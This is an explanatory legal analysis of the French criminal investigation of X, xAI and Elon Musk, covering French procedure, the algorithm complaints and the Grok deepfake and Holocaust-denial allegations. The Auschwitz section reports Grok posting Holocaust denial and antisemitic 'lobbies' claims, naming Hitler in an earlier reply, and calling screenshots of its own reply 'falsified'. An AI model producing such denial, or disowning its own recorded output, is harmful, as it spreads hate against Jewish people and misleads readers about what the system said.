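# The French criminal investigation of X over Grok deepfakes and the search of its Paris offices

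## The parties to the case and the stages of a French criminal investigation

French authorities have been investigating the social network X since January 2025. The suspects are X Corp, which runs the network; xAI, which built its chatbot, Grok; their holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp; Elon Musk, who controls all three; and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive. The case covers nine suspected offences, including complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, publishing sexual deepfakes (sexual images or sound of real people, made by software without their consent), denying crimes against humanity, and interfering with a computer system and extracting data from it. In May 2026, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place all five suspects under formal investigation (Paris prosecutor's office, 2026). A French judge gives that status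 to a suspect against whom there is serious or consistent evidence. No public report of such a decision had appeared by early December 2026, and no court has set a trial. X "categorically denies any wrongdoing", according to a statement quoted in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026).

### The companies and the two executives

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, merged it into a new company, X Corp, the following spring, and then renamed the network X. He also registered an artificial intelligence company, xAI, in March 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that answers questions and makes or alters pictures on request. People can use Grok from inside X (GBH, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026), so the pictures in this case were made with xAI's software and spread on X Corp's network.

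Those two companies have since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, xAI acquired X Corp's parent, X Holdings, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX then acquired X.AI Holdings Corp on 2 February 2026, one day before French investigators searched X's Paris offices. The prospectus describes both deals as transactions "between entities under common control". This is an accounting term and doesn't prove anything about criminal responsibility, but it would make it awkward to present X and xAI as unrelated.

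SpaceX has been a listed company since 12 June 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Musk is its founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and his special shares, with ten votes each, let him decide most shareholder votes. The French prosecutors' request names X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI, but not their parent company, SpaceX.

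xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced a further change, to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The French prosecutors use the original name, xAI, which is the name to look for in documents about the case.

Musk was X's chief executive until June 2023, then became executive chairman and chief technology officer. Yaccarino succeeded him as chief executive on 5 June 2023 and announced her departure on 9 July 2025. Prosecutors summoned both as X's "de facto and de jure" managers at the time of the events, terms that cover anyone who ran the company in practice, whatever their title, as well as anyone who formally held the office. Musk is therefore not excluded from the case merely because Yaccarino was chief executive for two years.

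Yaccarino had left X before Grok produced the posts about Auschwitz that prosecutors took up in November 2025, and before the wave of deepfakes that began in late December. The prosecutors' statement of May 2026 lists nine offences and five suspects but does not link the offences to individual suspects, so it is unclear which ones they attribute to her. The judges would have to settle this before acting on the request, because they place a person under formal investigation on the basis of specified facts, not for a case as a whole.

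### Prosecutors, gendarmes and judges

The Paris prosecutor's office (the *parquet de Paris*), led by Laure Beccuau, opened the case, and its cybercrime section handled it. The section, known internally as J3, can take on computer crime from anywhere in France. Its head, the magistrate Johanna Brousse, was already known for the investigation that led to the arrest of Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, at a Paris airport in August 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries*.

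Prosecutors direct an investigation, but officers carry it out. In this case, the officers are gendarmes, members of a military force that shares police powers with the civilian police. Their national cyber unit, the Unité nationale cyber (UNCyber), specialises in this kind of case. English-language accounts tend to miss the distinction between gendarmes and police. *FACTBOX-Why are French prosecutors investigating Elon Musk's X?*, published by Devdiscourse, says the case went to "the police" on 9 July 2025, but gendarmes searched X's offices, as Noude (2026) notes in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*.

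Investigating judges (*juges d'instruction*) are a separate institution with no close American or British equivalent. They are members of the bench, and no superior can tell them how to decide a case. They must by law look for evidence both for and against the suspect. They question suspects, commission experts, order searches and instruct the gendarmes, but they do not try the case afterwards.

The difference between prosecutor and judge matters because X has called the investigation "politically motivated" and Musk has called the search a "political attack". French prosecutors belong to a hierarchy headed by the justice minister. In *Moulin v. France* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that they were not independent enough of the government to count as a judicial authority when someone is in detention. Since 2013, the law has forbidden the minister to give them instructions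 in individual cases. X can cite this hierarchy to support its objection, but it is not evidence that any minister interfered here. The objection also carries much less weight against the judges who have had the case since May 2026.

### From a report to a trial

A French criminal case usually starts with a report to the prosecutor. Anyone can make one, and under Article 40 of the Code of Criminal Procedure a public official who learns of a serious or mid-level offence at work must do so. The reports about X came from a member of parliament, Eric Bothorel, and from a cybersecurity director in the public administration. The prosecutor alone decides whether to close the file, choose a lesser measure such as a warning, or investigate. The Code sets no minimum level of evidence for opening an investigation. At this stage a suspect has nothing to contest and may not know about the case. If the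 prosecutor closes the file, the complainant can appeal to the prosecutor's superior.

If the prosecutor goes ahead, the next stage is the **preliminary investigation**. Officers gather documents and statements under the prosecutor's direction, and again no threshold of evidence applies. The defence is weakest at this stage because the file is secret and suspects have no general right to read it, although someone whom officers questioned or searched more than a year earlier can ask the prosecutor for access. X complained in July 2025 that the investigation undermined its right to due process. The complaint has some force as a description of how little a suspect sees at this stage, but it is a weaker argument against holding the investigation at all, since French law grants most of the defence's rights later, before a judge or at trial.

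A **search** (*perquisition*, usually called a raid in the press) can take place during the preliminary investigation, as it did at X. Because the prosecutor is a party to the case, the search requires either the occupier's written consent or a reasoned order from the judge of liberties and detention. The judge can authorise it only if the suspected offence carries at least three years in prison and the investigation requires the search. A person who has not been prosecuted within six months of the search can ask that judge to annul it. If a judicial investigation has begun, those with standing in it take their objections to the investigating chamber, a division of the court of appeal.

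Officers can also question a suspect, either in police custody, which holds the person for a limited time, or in a **voluntary interview** (*audition libre*), which the suspect may leave at any moment. For a voluntary interview, Article 61-1 requires plausible reasons to suspect the person of an offence, and the officers must first explain which offence, when and where. The suspect may stay silent, have an interpreter and, for any offence that carries prison, bring a lawyer. A witness is someone officers have no reason to suspect. Investigators heard X's employees as witnesses, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

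French law requires a person summoned to a "voluntary" interview to attend, but they are free to leave. If they ignore the summons, a prosecutor can authorise officers to fetch them. Musk did not appear on 20 April 2026, as Turki (2026) reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, and French officers could not fetch him from Texas.

At the end of a preliminary investigation, the prosecutor can close the case, send a suspect directly to trial, or open a **judicial investigation** (*information judiciaire*). The law requires a judicial investigation for the most serious category of offence, such as murder or rape. For the middle category, the *délit*, the prosecutor chooses. All nine offences in the X case are *délits*, and the Paris office chose to open a judicial investigation. One advantage of doing so is that an investigating judge can issue an arrest warrant for a suspect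 who lives abroad.

The introductory requisition, which the Paris prosecutor's office signed on 6 May 2026, opens this stage. The suspects cannot veto it. The judges may investigate only the facts it describes, and must ask the prosecutor to extend the case if they come across others. They may add suspects to those it names, and they may turn down the prosecutor's request concerning any of the five.

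The judges can then give each suspect one of two statuses. Article 80-1 of the Code permits **formal investigation** (*mise en examen*) only where serious or consistent evidence makes it plausible that the person took part in the offence, as perpetrator or accomplice. Because the evidence can be either serious or consistent, several modest pieces that point the same way can be enough. Before opening a formal investigation of someone, the judge must let them respond, with a lawyer, and must be satisfied that the lighter status would not be enough.

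That lighter status is **assisted witness** (*témoin assisté*). It is for someone named in a complaint, or someone against whom there is some evidence but not enough for formal investigation. Anyone the prosecutor names in the requisition must have at least this status, so the judges could not question them as an ordinary witness. An assisted witness has a lawyer, sees the file and can ask to confront accusers. The judge cannot detain assisted witnesses, impose bail on them or send them to trial without first placing them under formal investigation.

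Formal investigation brings more restrictions and more rights. The judge can require bail, forbid travel or take a passport, and another judge can order detention in serious cases. The suspect can read the file through a lawyer, request new interviews or expert reports, and ask the investigating chamber to annul the status or earlier steps in the case, including those from the preliminary stage. The suspect can also ask the judge to reduce the status to assisted witness. X has objected from the start to an investigation it could not see into. Formal investigation would give its lawyers access to the file, though it is presumably the step they would most like to avoid.

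The process can continue even if a suspect stays abroad. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the Paris office asked the judges to summon the five and, if they fail to appear, to issue a warrant with the same effect as formal investigation. A person who does not appear has a much weaker claim to the rights just described than one who does.

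When the judges think they have finished, they send the file to the prosecutor and the parties, who can make final requests and arguments. The judges then decide whether there is enough evidence that a particular suspect committed a particular offence, a stricter test than the one for formal investigation. If not, they dismiss the case (*non-lieu*). If so, they send that suspect to the criminal court, where three professional judges normally sit without a jury for *délits* of this seriousness. Prosecutors can appeal a dismissal, and so can victims who have joined the case. A suspect generally cannot appeal the order to stand trial and must make the argument in court instead. The whole process can take years.

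### Two errors in English-language reports

The case was criminal from the beginning. The offences that prosecutors were examining in July 2025, fraudulent extraction of data and interference with an automated data-processing system, come from the French Penal Code, and Hendrix already describes that stage as a criminal investigation. The February search used powers that exist only in criminal procedure. In May 2026 the investigation changed hands, and several outlets reported that the case had turned criminal. The Washington Examiner's headline was *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry*, and Euronews' *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (2026) described prosecutors as "escalating" their work into a criminal probe.

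Some news reports also mistook the formal investigation for a criminal charge. The Washington Examiner called the May step an "indictment", and Newsday wrote that prosecutors were "seeking charges" against Musk. Translation probably accounts for some of this. The Paris prosecutor's office introduced its list of nine offences with *des chefs de*, roughly "under the heads of", which the machine translation that Hendrix published renders as "on the following charges". The list defines what the judges are to investigate, and nobody had been charged with anything.

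An American indictment or an English charge starts a prosecution, and the accused is headed for court unless something intervenes, such as a guilty plea or a dismissal. A French judge places a suspect under formal investigation while still collecting evidence for both sides, and may later drop the case. The steps differ mainly in function. Their evidence requirements are closer, since an American grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, and the French standard of "serious or consistent evidence" is not obviously lower. Some reporters use "preliminary charges" as a compromise, which at least conveys that the step is serious and that the suspect may face bail or a travel ban. The nearest French counterpart to a charge is the order that sends a suspect to trial, and no judge has issued one in this case.

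## January to July 2025: complaints about X's algorithm and X's refusal to hand it over

The case began with X's recommendation algorithm, which selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. It did not yet involve Grok. On 12 January 2025, Bothorel and the cybersecurity director each sent a report to the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office. Both reports described recent changes to the algorithm as a threat to democratic debate.

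### What the two reports alleged

Bothorel sits in the National Assembly for President Emmanuel Macron's party and works on technology policy. He objected to "recent changes to the X algorithm" and to Musk's apparent interference in running the network. He wrote that users were seeing a narrower range of voices, and that X had not made clear why it changed the algorithm or how it made moderation decisions, according to Courthouse News' *France probes X over claims algorithm enabled 'foreign interference'* (2025), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report. *France opens probe into Musk's X over algorithm* (Goury-Laffont and Marzolf, 2025) quotes another passage, in which Bothorel called Musk's involvement in X and in several European elections "a real danger and threat to our democracies". Three days before the letter, Musk had streamed an interview on X with Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right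 party Alternative for Germany, which was campaigning for the February election.

Bothorel also supplied the case's original legal theory. According to the prosecutors' summary, he argued that biased algorithms had probably distorted the operation of an automated data-processing system, an offence under the Penal Code. He told Euractiv, in an article republished by the Kyiv Post, that he chose prosecutors over regulators "in light of the silence from European authorities". The European Commission had been investigating X since December 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, but had not yet imposed a penalty. Aurore Lalucq, a French member of the European Parliament, had complained about the algorithm to the French media regulator, Arcom, which referred the matter to Ireland because X has its European headquarters there. The Commission added X's algorithms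 to its inquiry that same month, according to a Politico report partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*.

In a narrower report, the cybersecurity director described a "major modification" of the algorithm, after which he said X offered "an enormous amount of hateful, racist, anti-LGBT+ and homophobic political content" meant to skew debate in France. The weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* revealed the report in February, and Politico then obtained a copy.

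The passages that AFP and Politico quoted are thin evidence, because they contain no comparison of feeds before and after a given date and identify no change to the code. People could have seen more hateful posts because X had altered the ranking, but also because X was removing fewer posts, other users had left, or the software was responding to what people clicked on. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, has the same weakness. Despite obstacles to research, it records a shift in the opinions represented on X since Musk's purchase, but such a shift doesn't by itself show that anyone changed the algorithm. Laurent Buanec, X's director in France, denied the substance of the complaints on 22 January, saying that the algorithm was "built in a way to avoid offering you hateful content".

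### From the first checks to the gendarmes

The prosecutor's office confirmed the investigation on 7 February, after French media reported it. Magistrates and specialised assistants in the cybercrime section were then reviewing Bothorel's report and making the first technical checks. Over the following months they gathered contributions from French researchers and material from public bodies.

On 9 July, the office handed the investigation to the gendarmerie, and Beccuau announced this two days later in a statement (Paris prosecutor's office, 2025). She said the two January reports concerned the supposed use of X's algorithm "à des fins d'ingérence étrangère" (for foreign interference). The investigation targeted X as a company and unnamed individuals. She did not name the researchers or the public bodies, or give any of their findings. AFP's English report changed her "public institutions"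 to "political institutions", a small error that matters because X alleges a political motive.

Several reports date the opening of the case to July because of this announcement. Reuters' *Why are French prosecutors investigating Elon Musk's X?* gives 12 January. Beccuau's statement supports the earlier date, since she spoke of referring an investigation that was already open.

The complaints were about foreign interference, but the case depended on two computer offences whose definitions do not mention politics, elections or foreign states. A French law of 2024 allows heavier penalties for certain offences committed on behalf of a foreign interest. AFP reported that prosecutors had not applied it in July 2025, though they could do so later. It was not in their May 2026 list either.

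### Can an owner commit a computer offence against its own system?

Under Article 323-2 of the *Code pénal*, anyone who obstructs or distorts (*fausser*) the operation of an automated data-processing system faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. Examples include flooding a server until it stops responding, which obstructs its operation, and installing a program that makes it produce false results, which distorts it. Article 323-3 sets the same penalties for fraudulently entering, extracting, holding, copying, transmitting, deleting or altering data. French law does not define "automated data-processing system", and the courts read the term broadly, so it should easily cover X's recommendation algorithm.

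Article 323-2 is harder to apply here because X owns the recommender and nobody broke into it. The prosecutors' theory has to be that a company can distort its own system by changing it. The article's text leaves some room for this, since it does not require an outsider or unauthorised access, and it omits the word "fraudulently", which appears in Article 323-3.

An old precedent also supports punishing an insider. Jean-Claude Z., chief accountant of a chamber of commerce in Le Puy-en-Velay, ran its accounting system. He used a utility program to change entries already recorded as final, and said that he was correcting mistakes. The trial and appeal courts convicted him under Article 323-3, and the Cour de cassation (1999), France's highest criminal court, upheld the conviction. He had broken accounting rules rather than rules about hacking, and the judges held that altering data in breach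 of those rules was enough, even though he had a right to use the system and meant no harm.

A prosecutor could build a similar argument against X. The DSA requires platforms to tell users the main criteria they use to recommend content. If X secretly changed those criteria, its breach of that duty might serve the same purpose in the argument as the accounting rules did in 1999. Bothorel's complaint about unclear criteria would fit this argument, though prosecutors have not said publicly which rule they think X broke.

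The purpose of the law weighs against this. The two offences derive from *Loi n° 88-19 du 5 janvier 1988 relative à la fraude informatique* (1988), a computer fraud act whose first provision punishes people who fraudulently enter a system. The Penal Code places them among offences against property, and a law course from UNJF, a French online university for law, introduces them as a response to hacking. On that reading, the system's owner is the victim. French courts must also interpret criminal statutes strictly, so they cannot extend an offence to cover conduct just because it seems harmful.

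X's lawyers could also cite a more recent ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°2790 du 7 janvier 2020 (18-84.755)* (2020). The tax authorities had found pharmacy software with a password-protected function for erasing cash sales before the pharmacist closed the accounts. Prosecutors suspected the two companies behind it of supplying a tool for computer offences, which required that a pharmacist's use of the tool be such an offence. The court ruled that it was not. A person who has the right to access and modify data does not commit these offences by deleting some of it, provided that he does not hide the deletions from any other users of the system. The judges applied this to all of Articles 323-1 to 323-3, including the offence of distorting a system.

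The two rulings are compatible because the accountant altered final entries in his employer's books, while the pharmacists erased their own data before it became final. X's position seems closer to the pharmacists', since it clearly has the right to modify its own software. But the 2020 ruling protects only those who do not hide what they do from other users, so the case against X would have to show that it hid its changes from them. It isn't clear that someone scrolling through a feed is a "user of the system" in the judges' sense, and both rulings concerned stored data, not how a system operates.

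The word "distort" raises a further problem. A court can tell when someone has falsified an accounting system because the system has a correct output, but a feed has no correct order. A recommender that promotes the posts its owner likes may be working as designed. Prosecutors would need a standard, such as X's public description of how the feed works, and evidence that the feed departed from it. The theory is arguable, but it looks weak without proof of a hidden change.

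The extraction offence was even less clear in July 2025. Parliament added "extract" to Article 323-3 in 2014 to cover copying data while leaving the original in place. Beccuau did not say whose data had been extracted, by whom, or why X would lack the right to it. Prosecutors suggested that the concern was users' data when they added three offences involving personal data and private correspondence in May 2026.

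### "Organised group"

Prosecutors alleged that an organised group (*bande organisée*) had committed both offences. The Penal Code defines this as any group formed, or agreement made, to prepare one or more offences, where some concrete act shows the preparation. The courts also look for planning and a degree of structure. A company already has structure, so the prosecutor's difficulty is showing that people inside it planned an offence together.

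The label doubles the maximum prison sentence to ten years, the figure the Paris office gave, and the maximum fine to €300,000. A company can be fined five times as much as an individual, or €1.5 million here. That is a small sum for X, which risked an EU penalty that AFP put in the billions. Other penalties would do X more harm. A court can bar a convicted individual for up to five years from the professional activity in which the offence took place, and it can also restrict a company's activity.

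Until 2023, the ten-year maximum applied only to attacks on state systems holding personal data. *Amendement n° CL722* (Cubertafon, Lingemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing that restriction to protect companies from ransomware, programs that lock files until the victim pays. It explained that investigators could not use their powers against organised crime when the victim was not the state. The change became law in January 2023. Prosecutors have since used the extended provision to investigate X over its own software.

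X objected that the organised-crime label was "usually reserved for drug cartels or mafia groups" and would let police wiretap its employees' personal devices, according to Courthouse News' *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025). Organised-crime procedure does allow wiretaps and other surveillance with a judge's permission, although no public evidence shows that investigators used them on X's staff. The comparison with cartels is less convincing, because the deputies extended the provision with computer crime in mind and the Paris prosecutor's office had already used the label against Durov in 2024.

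### The request and the refusal

On 19 July 2025, the prosecutor's office sent X a formal judicial request. X announced two days later that it had refused, "as we have a legal right to do".

X and the prosecutors disagree about what the request covered. X said that the authorities wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about every post on the network. Prosecutors replied that they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for investigators to see it in confidence, according to ThePrint's *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe on algorithm*, a Reuters report. They added in another Reuters report, FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025), that they had not asked for private data. Part of the dispute may be about wording, since most posts on X are public and data about them is not "private". The two accounts still conflict over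 whether prosecutors asked for anything besides the algorithm. Neither side appears to have published the request, so it is impossible to say which account is accurate.

The data would have been useful because a modern recommender learns from what users do, so its code alone may not show why it promotes one post over another. To find out whether X favours certain political content, an expert would want to run the software on real posts or compare the posts it selects with all those available. According to China Daily, investigators told Politico that they needed the algorithm to examine issues "brought to light by the initial investigations and expert reports". This suggests that they did not yet have proof.

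The parts of X's statement that the press quoted did not identify the "legal right" it relied on. This was most likely the privilege against self-incrimination, on which European case law is mixed. In *Funke v. France* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France for penalising a man who refused to give customs officers his bank statements. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the same court held that the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. X could therefore argue that France may not punish it for refusing to hand over the algorithm, but it would have a weak case against investigators seizing it. Reuters reported that ignoring such a request can lead to anything from a fine to obstruction charges.

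The refusal also fits a pattern alleged by investigators, who say X failed to provide basic subscriber information in several hate-speech and antisemitism cases, which delayed those inquiries.

### The researchers X named

X used much of its statement to criticise two people who, it said, the authorities had chosen to analyse its data. David Chavalarias, a mathematician, directs the Paris Complex Systems Institute, and Maziyar Panahi leads its artificial intelligence platform, according to Capital Brief's *X refuses to hand over data for politically motivated French probe*. X accused both of "open hostility". AFP linked them to HelloQuitteX, a project that helps people leave X and take their contacts to other networks.

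Panahi denied any part in the investigation. He told Reuters that X had named him by mistake because of his past research with Chavalarias, and he threatened to sue for defamation if he received hate speech as a result. X stood by its statement. Chavalarias did not respond to Reuters, and prosecutors have not publicly said what role, if any, he had.

If prosecutors did want Chavalarias as a neutral expert, X had good reason to object, because someone who campaigns for users to leave a network should not decide whether its owner rigged it. If he only gave investigators his research, his views would affect how much weight the research deserves but would not disqualify it, since complainants and witnesses are often hostile to a suspect. In either case, the remedy would have been a different expert, but X refused to give the algorithm to anyone.

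### Was the investigation politically motivated?

X accused prosecutors of "distorting French law" for political ends and, ultimately, to restrict speech. It said Bothorel had instigated the case and that his allegation of manipulation for foreign interference was "completely false". X did not mention the other complainant, as Belanger (2025) pointed out in *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*. But the omission helps X's argument less than it might seem to, because the other complainant worked for the state.

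Bothorel answered by defending the independence of French judges and prosecutors, a concept he said seemed "completely upended in the United States at the moment". He said he supported free speech within limits and argued that "the absence of responsibility and oversight endangers freedom just as much as prohibitions". He also asked whether X considered itself above French, European and even American law. He offered no evidence that X had manipulated its algorithm, but finding any was by then the investigators' job.

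Some facts support X's suspicion. The deputy who made the first complaint belonged to the president's party and openly objected to Musk's politics. The cybersecurity director complained about political content, much of which may be offensive but legal. The case became public days before a summit on artificial intelligence in Paris. The organisers had invited Musk, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, planned to attend. The timing is weak evidence, however, because prosecutors were confirming what the press had already reported.

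Bothorel is a politician, but he could only report X, not order an investigation, and the prosecutors spent six months on checks before they brought in the gendarmes. His complaint therefore does not make the prosecution political. The best test is how the same office treats platforms that Musk does not own. It had pursued Telegram's founder before it received any complaint about X's algorithm. In August 2025, it opened an investigation of the streaming platform Kick after a French streamer, Jean Pormanove, died. In November, it announced an investigation of TikTok that included the same offence of distorting a data-processing system. That case also followed a report from a deputy, Arthur Delaporte, but he belongs to the opposition Socialists and was concerned that TikTok's algorithm could push vulnerable people towards suicide.

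The TikTok case is the strongest evidence against X's accusation, because prosecutors applied the same unusual theory to a company with no connection to Musk or the American right. It came four months after X's complaint, so a determined sceptic could call it an attempt to look even-handed. It also doesn't rule out a general hostility to foreign platforms. But X needed to show something more specific, such as an instruction from a minister or harsher treatment than its competitors received, and it has not publicly done so. When X repeated the accusation after the February 2026 search, it cited the publicity prosecutors gave the operation, which it called "law enforcement theater", according to LexisNexis.

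X had a stronger argument when it said that prosecutors were distorting French law, a serious objection to the original case whatever their motives. Prosecutors were applying an offence designed for hackers to a company's control of its own product. They were relying on complaints that offered little proof, and they had not publicly explained what X was supposed to have done.

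## November 2025: Holocaust denial by Grok and child sexual abuse images on X

Four months after X refused to hand over its algorithm, prosecutors widened the case to include Grok posts that denied the mass murder in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. They also began to examine whether X was complicit in users keeping and sharing sexual images of minors. Both are established offences in France, so the case no longer depended entirely on a hacking law, but prosecutors still had to connect the offences to a company and its managers.

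### What Grok posted about Auschwitz

On 17 November 2025, Grok replied publicly, in French, under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. It described the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau as "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions, according to The Guardian's *French Authorities Investigate Alleged Holocaust Denial Posts on Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025). The SS used Zyklon B, a cyanide-based poison, to murder prisoners there. Grok attributed the accepted history to repressive laws, one-sided education and a cultural taboo. Further posts referred to "lobbies" with disproportionate influence over the media and politics, and Grok also listed Jewish public figures, according to Adamson's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (2025).

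*Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (LDH et SOS Racisme, 2025) includes a passage in which Grok also claimed that the traces of cyanide in the gas chambers were too slight for repeated killings. Holocaust deniers have used this argument for decades. It is wrong because killing lice takes a much higher concentration of the gas and much longer exposure than killing people, so the rooms where the SS deloused clothing kept more residue.

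The post was still visible at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday, after a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. It later disappeared. The Auschwitz museum had challenged it on X, and Grok then generated posts that called the Holocaust "indisputable". At least one other Grok post described screenshots of the original reply as "falsified". These later posts are not evidence of X's position, because Grok generated them in the same way as the original reply.

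X did not add any clarification to Grok's corrections, according to an Associated Press report that the blog plawiuk (2025) reposted. When AP reporters asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, its answers were accurate. The Guardian asked X for comment and received none.

Grok had produced antisemitic material before. In July 2025, a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "anti-white hate", and its answer was Adolf Hitler. xAI then announced that it was taking steps "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This makes it hard for xAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the November posts, though it could cite the announcement as evidence that it was trying to prevent them.

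### Who complained

On the evening of Wednesday 19 November, the ministers Roland Lescure (economy), Anne Le Hénanff (digital affairs) and Aurore Bergé (equality) announced that they had reported the posts to the prosecutor under Article 40. The prosecutor's office confirmed that night that it had added the posts to the investigation.

The next day, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme announced a joint complaint. They were also reporting the posts to Arcom and to Pharos, the police service for illegal online content. LDH president Nathalie Tehio called the complaint "unusual" because it concerned statements by a chatbot, which raised the question of what material xAI had trained it on. She said the association would file it "against X", partly because the legal origin of such posts is unclear, according to The Yeshiva World's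 *France Opens Criminal Probe Into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Over Holocaust Denial*.

The ministers' role offers only weak support for X's claim that the case is political, though X can also cite it. Ministers have a duty to make such reports, and a million people could have seen this post.

### The offence of contesting crimes against humanity

France made Holocaust denial a crime in 1990 by adding Article 24 bis to its press law of 29 July 1881. The article prohibits publicly contesting the existence of crimes against humanity, as defined in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, that were committed by the SS, by another group the tribunal declared criminal, or by a person convicted of such crimes. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

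Courts interpret "contesting" broadly, and the offence can cover statements much less direct than Grok's reply. The government's impact study in the Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (2026) describes a case about Twitter posts that called the Vél' d'Hiv round-up, the mass arrest of Jews in Paris in 1942, a "minor episode" of the deportation. The Cour de cassation ruled in 2020 that this gross understatement counted as contesting, and that a person can commit the offence through doubt or insinuation.

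The statement must also be public. A post with a million views easily meets that requirement, but the same answer in a private conversation with Grok probably would not, because courts don't treat confidential exchanges as public.

X would also have little success arguing that Article 24 bis violates free speech. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in 2016, and in *Garaudy v. France* (2003) the European Court of Human Rights refused to protect Holocaust denial. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) opens by quoting the Polish digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, who argued after an earlier Grok controversy that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". If he is right, Grok has no free-speech defence of its own, but a French court would still have to decide who is criminally responsible.

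The maximum sentence for this offence is below the three-year threshold for a search without consent, so prosecutors could not have searched X's offices for this offence alone. They also have only one year to act on it, although formal steps in the case restart that period. The requisition of May 2026 came less than six months after the posts.

### A speech offence without a speaker

Article 24 bis requires intent. Courts usually infer it from the words and from how much distance and objectivity the speaker showed. That makes sense when a person chose the words, but nobody at X or xAI chose Grok's. A language model generates its reply from patterns learned in training and from its developer's instructions, and presumably nobody read this one before it appeared.

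The text is therefore poor evidence of anyone's state of mind. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as an instruction that pushed Grok to doubt established history, or messages showing that managers had seen the post and chosen to leave it up. The two or three days it stayed online may help them more than its wording, since leaving a post up can be a human decision. Carelessness would not be enough, because French law requires intent for a *délit* unless Parliament has provided otherwise. Experts consulted by prosecutors believed that safeguards could have prevented hateful content from Grok, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026), but on its own that suggests negligence rather than intent.

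Press law has its own way of choosing a defendant, called cascade liability. A court looks first for the publisher or publication director, who authorised the text. If there is none, it turns to the writer, then the printer, and finally the distributors or sellers. A 1982 law sets a similar order for broadcasting and online media.

The cascade can reach a publisher without identifying a writer, but it is hard to apply to machine-written text. The director answers for a text because he had the chance to stop it, and Grok posts automatically. X could also argue that the network has no publication director, because X hosts posts and doesn't edit them. This argument is weaker for Grok's account, which belongs to the company, than for an ordinary user's. Grok cannot be held liable as the writer, because software has no legal personality, and the user who prompted the reply did not write it.

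A French court probably could not convict X Corp, xAI or X.AI Holdings Corp of denial, even though prosecutors want all three under formal investigation in the wider case. French courts can generally convict a company of an offence that its managers or representatives commit on its behalf, but the press law makes an exception for offences under the cascade. According to the government's study, that exception excludes companies from liability for denial altogether. Since Yaccarino had already left X, that leaves only Musk among the five suspects, unless the judges add someone else.

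The prosecutors' wording does not identify the offender either. Beccuau (2026) described the offence in May as denial "facilitée par l'intelligence artificielle Grok" (facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok), which implies that a person used Grok as a tool. That description would fit a user who got Grok to write denial better than it fits the reply of 17 November, unless the user in that exchange was trying to provoke the reply.

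A government bill against racism and antisemitism would make companies liable for denial and certain other hate-speech offences. EU law has called for such liability since 2008, and the European Commission has repeatedly raised with France the gap in its law. The bill would also punish hosts that fail to remove manifestly denialist content within 24 hours of an official request, fining companies up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. Bergé told the Senate in October that it would debate the bill on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026). Even if Parliament passes the bill, the new liability won't cover Grok's posts of November 2025, because a harsher criminal law cannot apply retroactively.

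### X's change of detection tool

Prosecutors added the allegations about sexual images of minors the same month, before the wave of Grok deepfakes. In the statement announcing the search of X's offices, Beccuau (2026) said the case was widened because of reports about Grok, and listed the offences involving minors without explaining where they came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk’s X Offices in France* (2026) links these allegations to a change in X's detection system. They therefore began with what users were sharing on X, before Grok generated its own sexualised images of minors.

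A platform typically detects such images by calculating a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, for each uploaded picture. It compares the hash with lists of hashes from abuse images that investigators or child-protection groups have already identified. Some hashes still match after someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. New images are not on these lists, so platforms also use software that estimates whether a picture shows abuse, and moderators can check the results.

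The platform then sends a report to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), with any information it has about the file, the account and the user's location. NCMEC passes reports linked to other countries to the authorities there. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

American law requires platforms to report the abuse material they know about, as Senator Marsha Blackburn reminded Yaccarino in an April 2025 letter about X's protection of children (Blackburn, 2025). It does not require them to search for it. EU law forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor everything users post. It was therefore not an offence in itself for X to stop using a particular detection tool.

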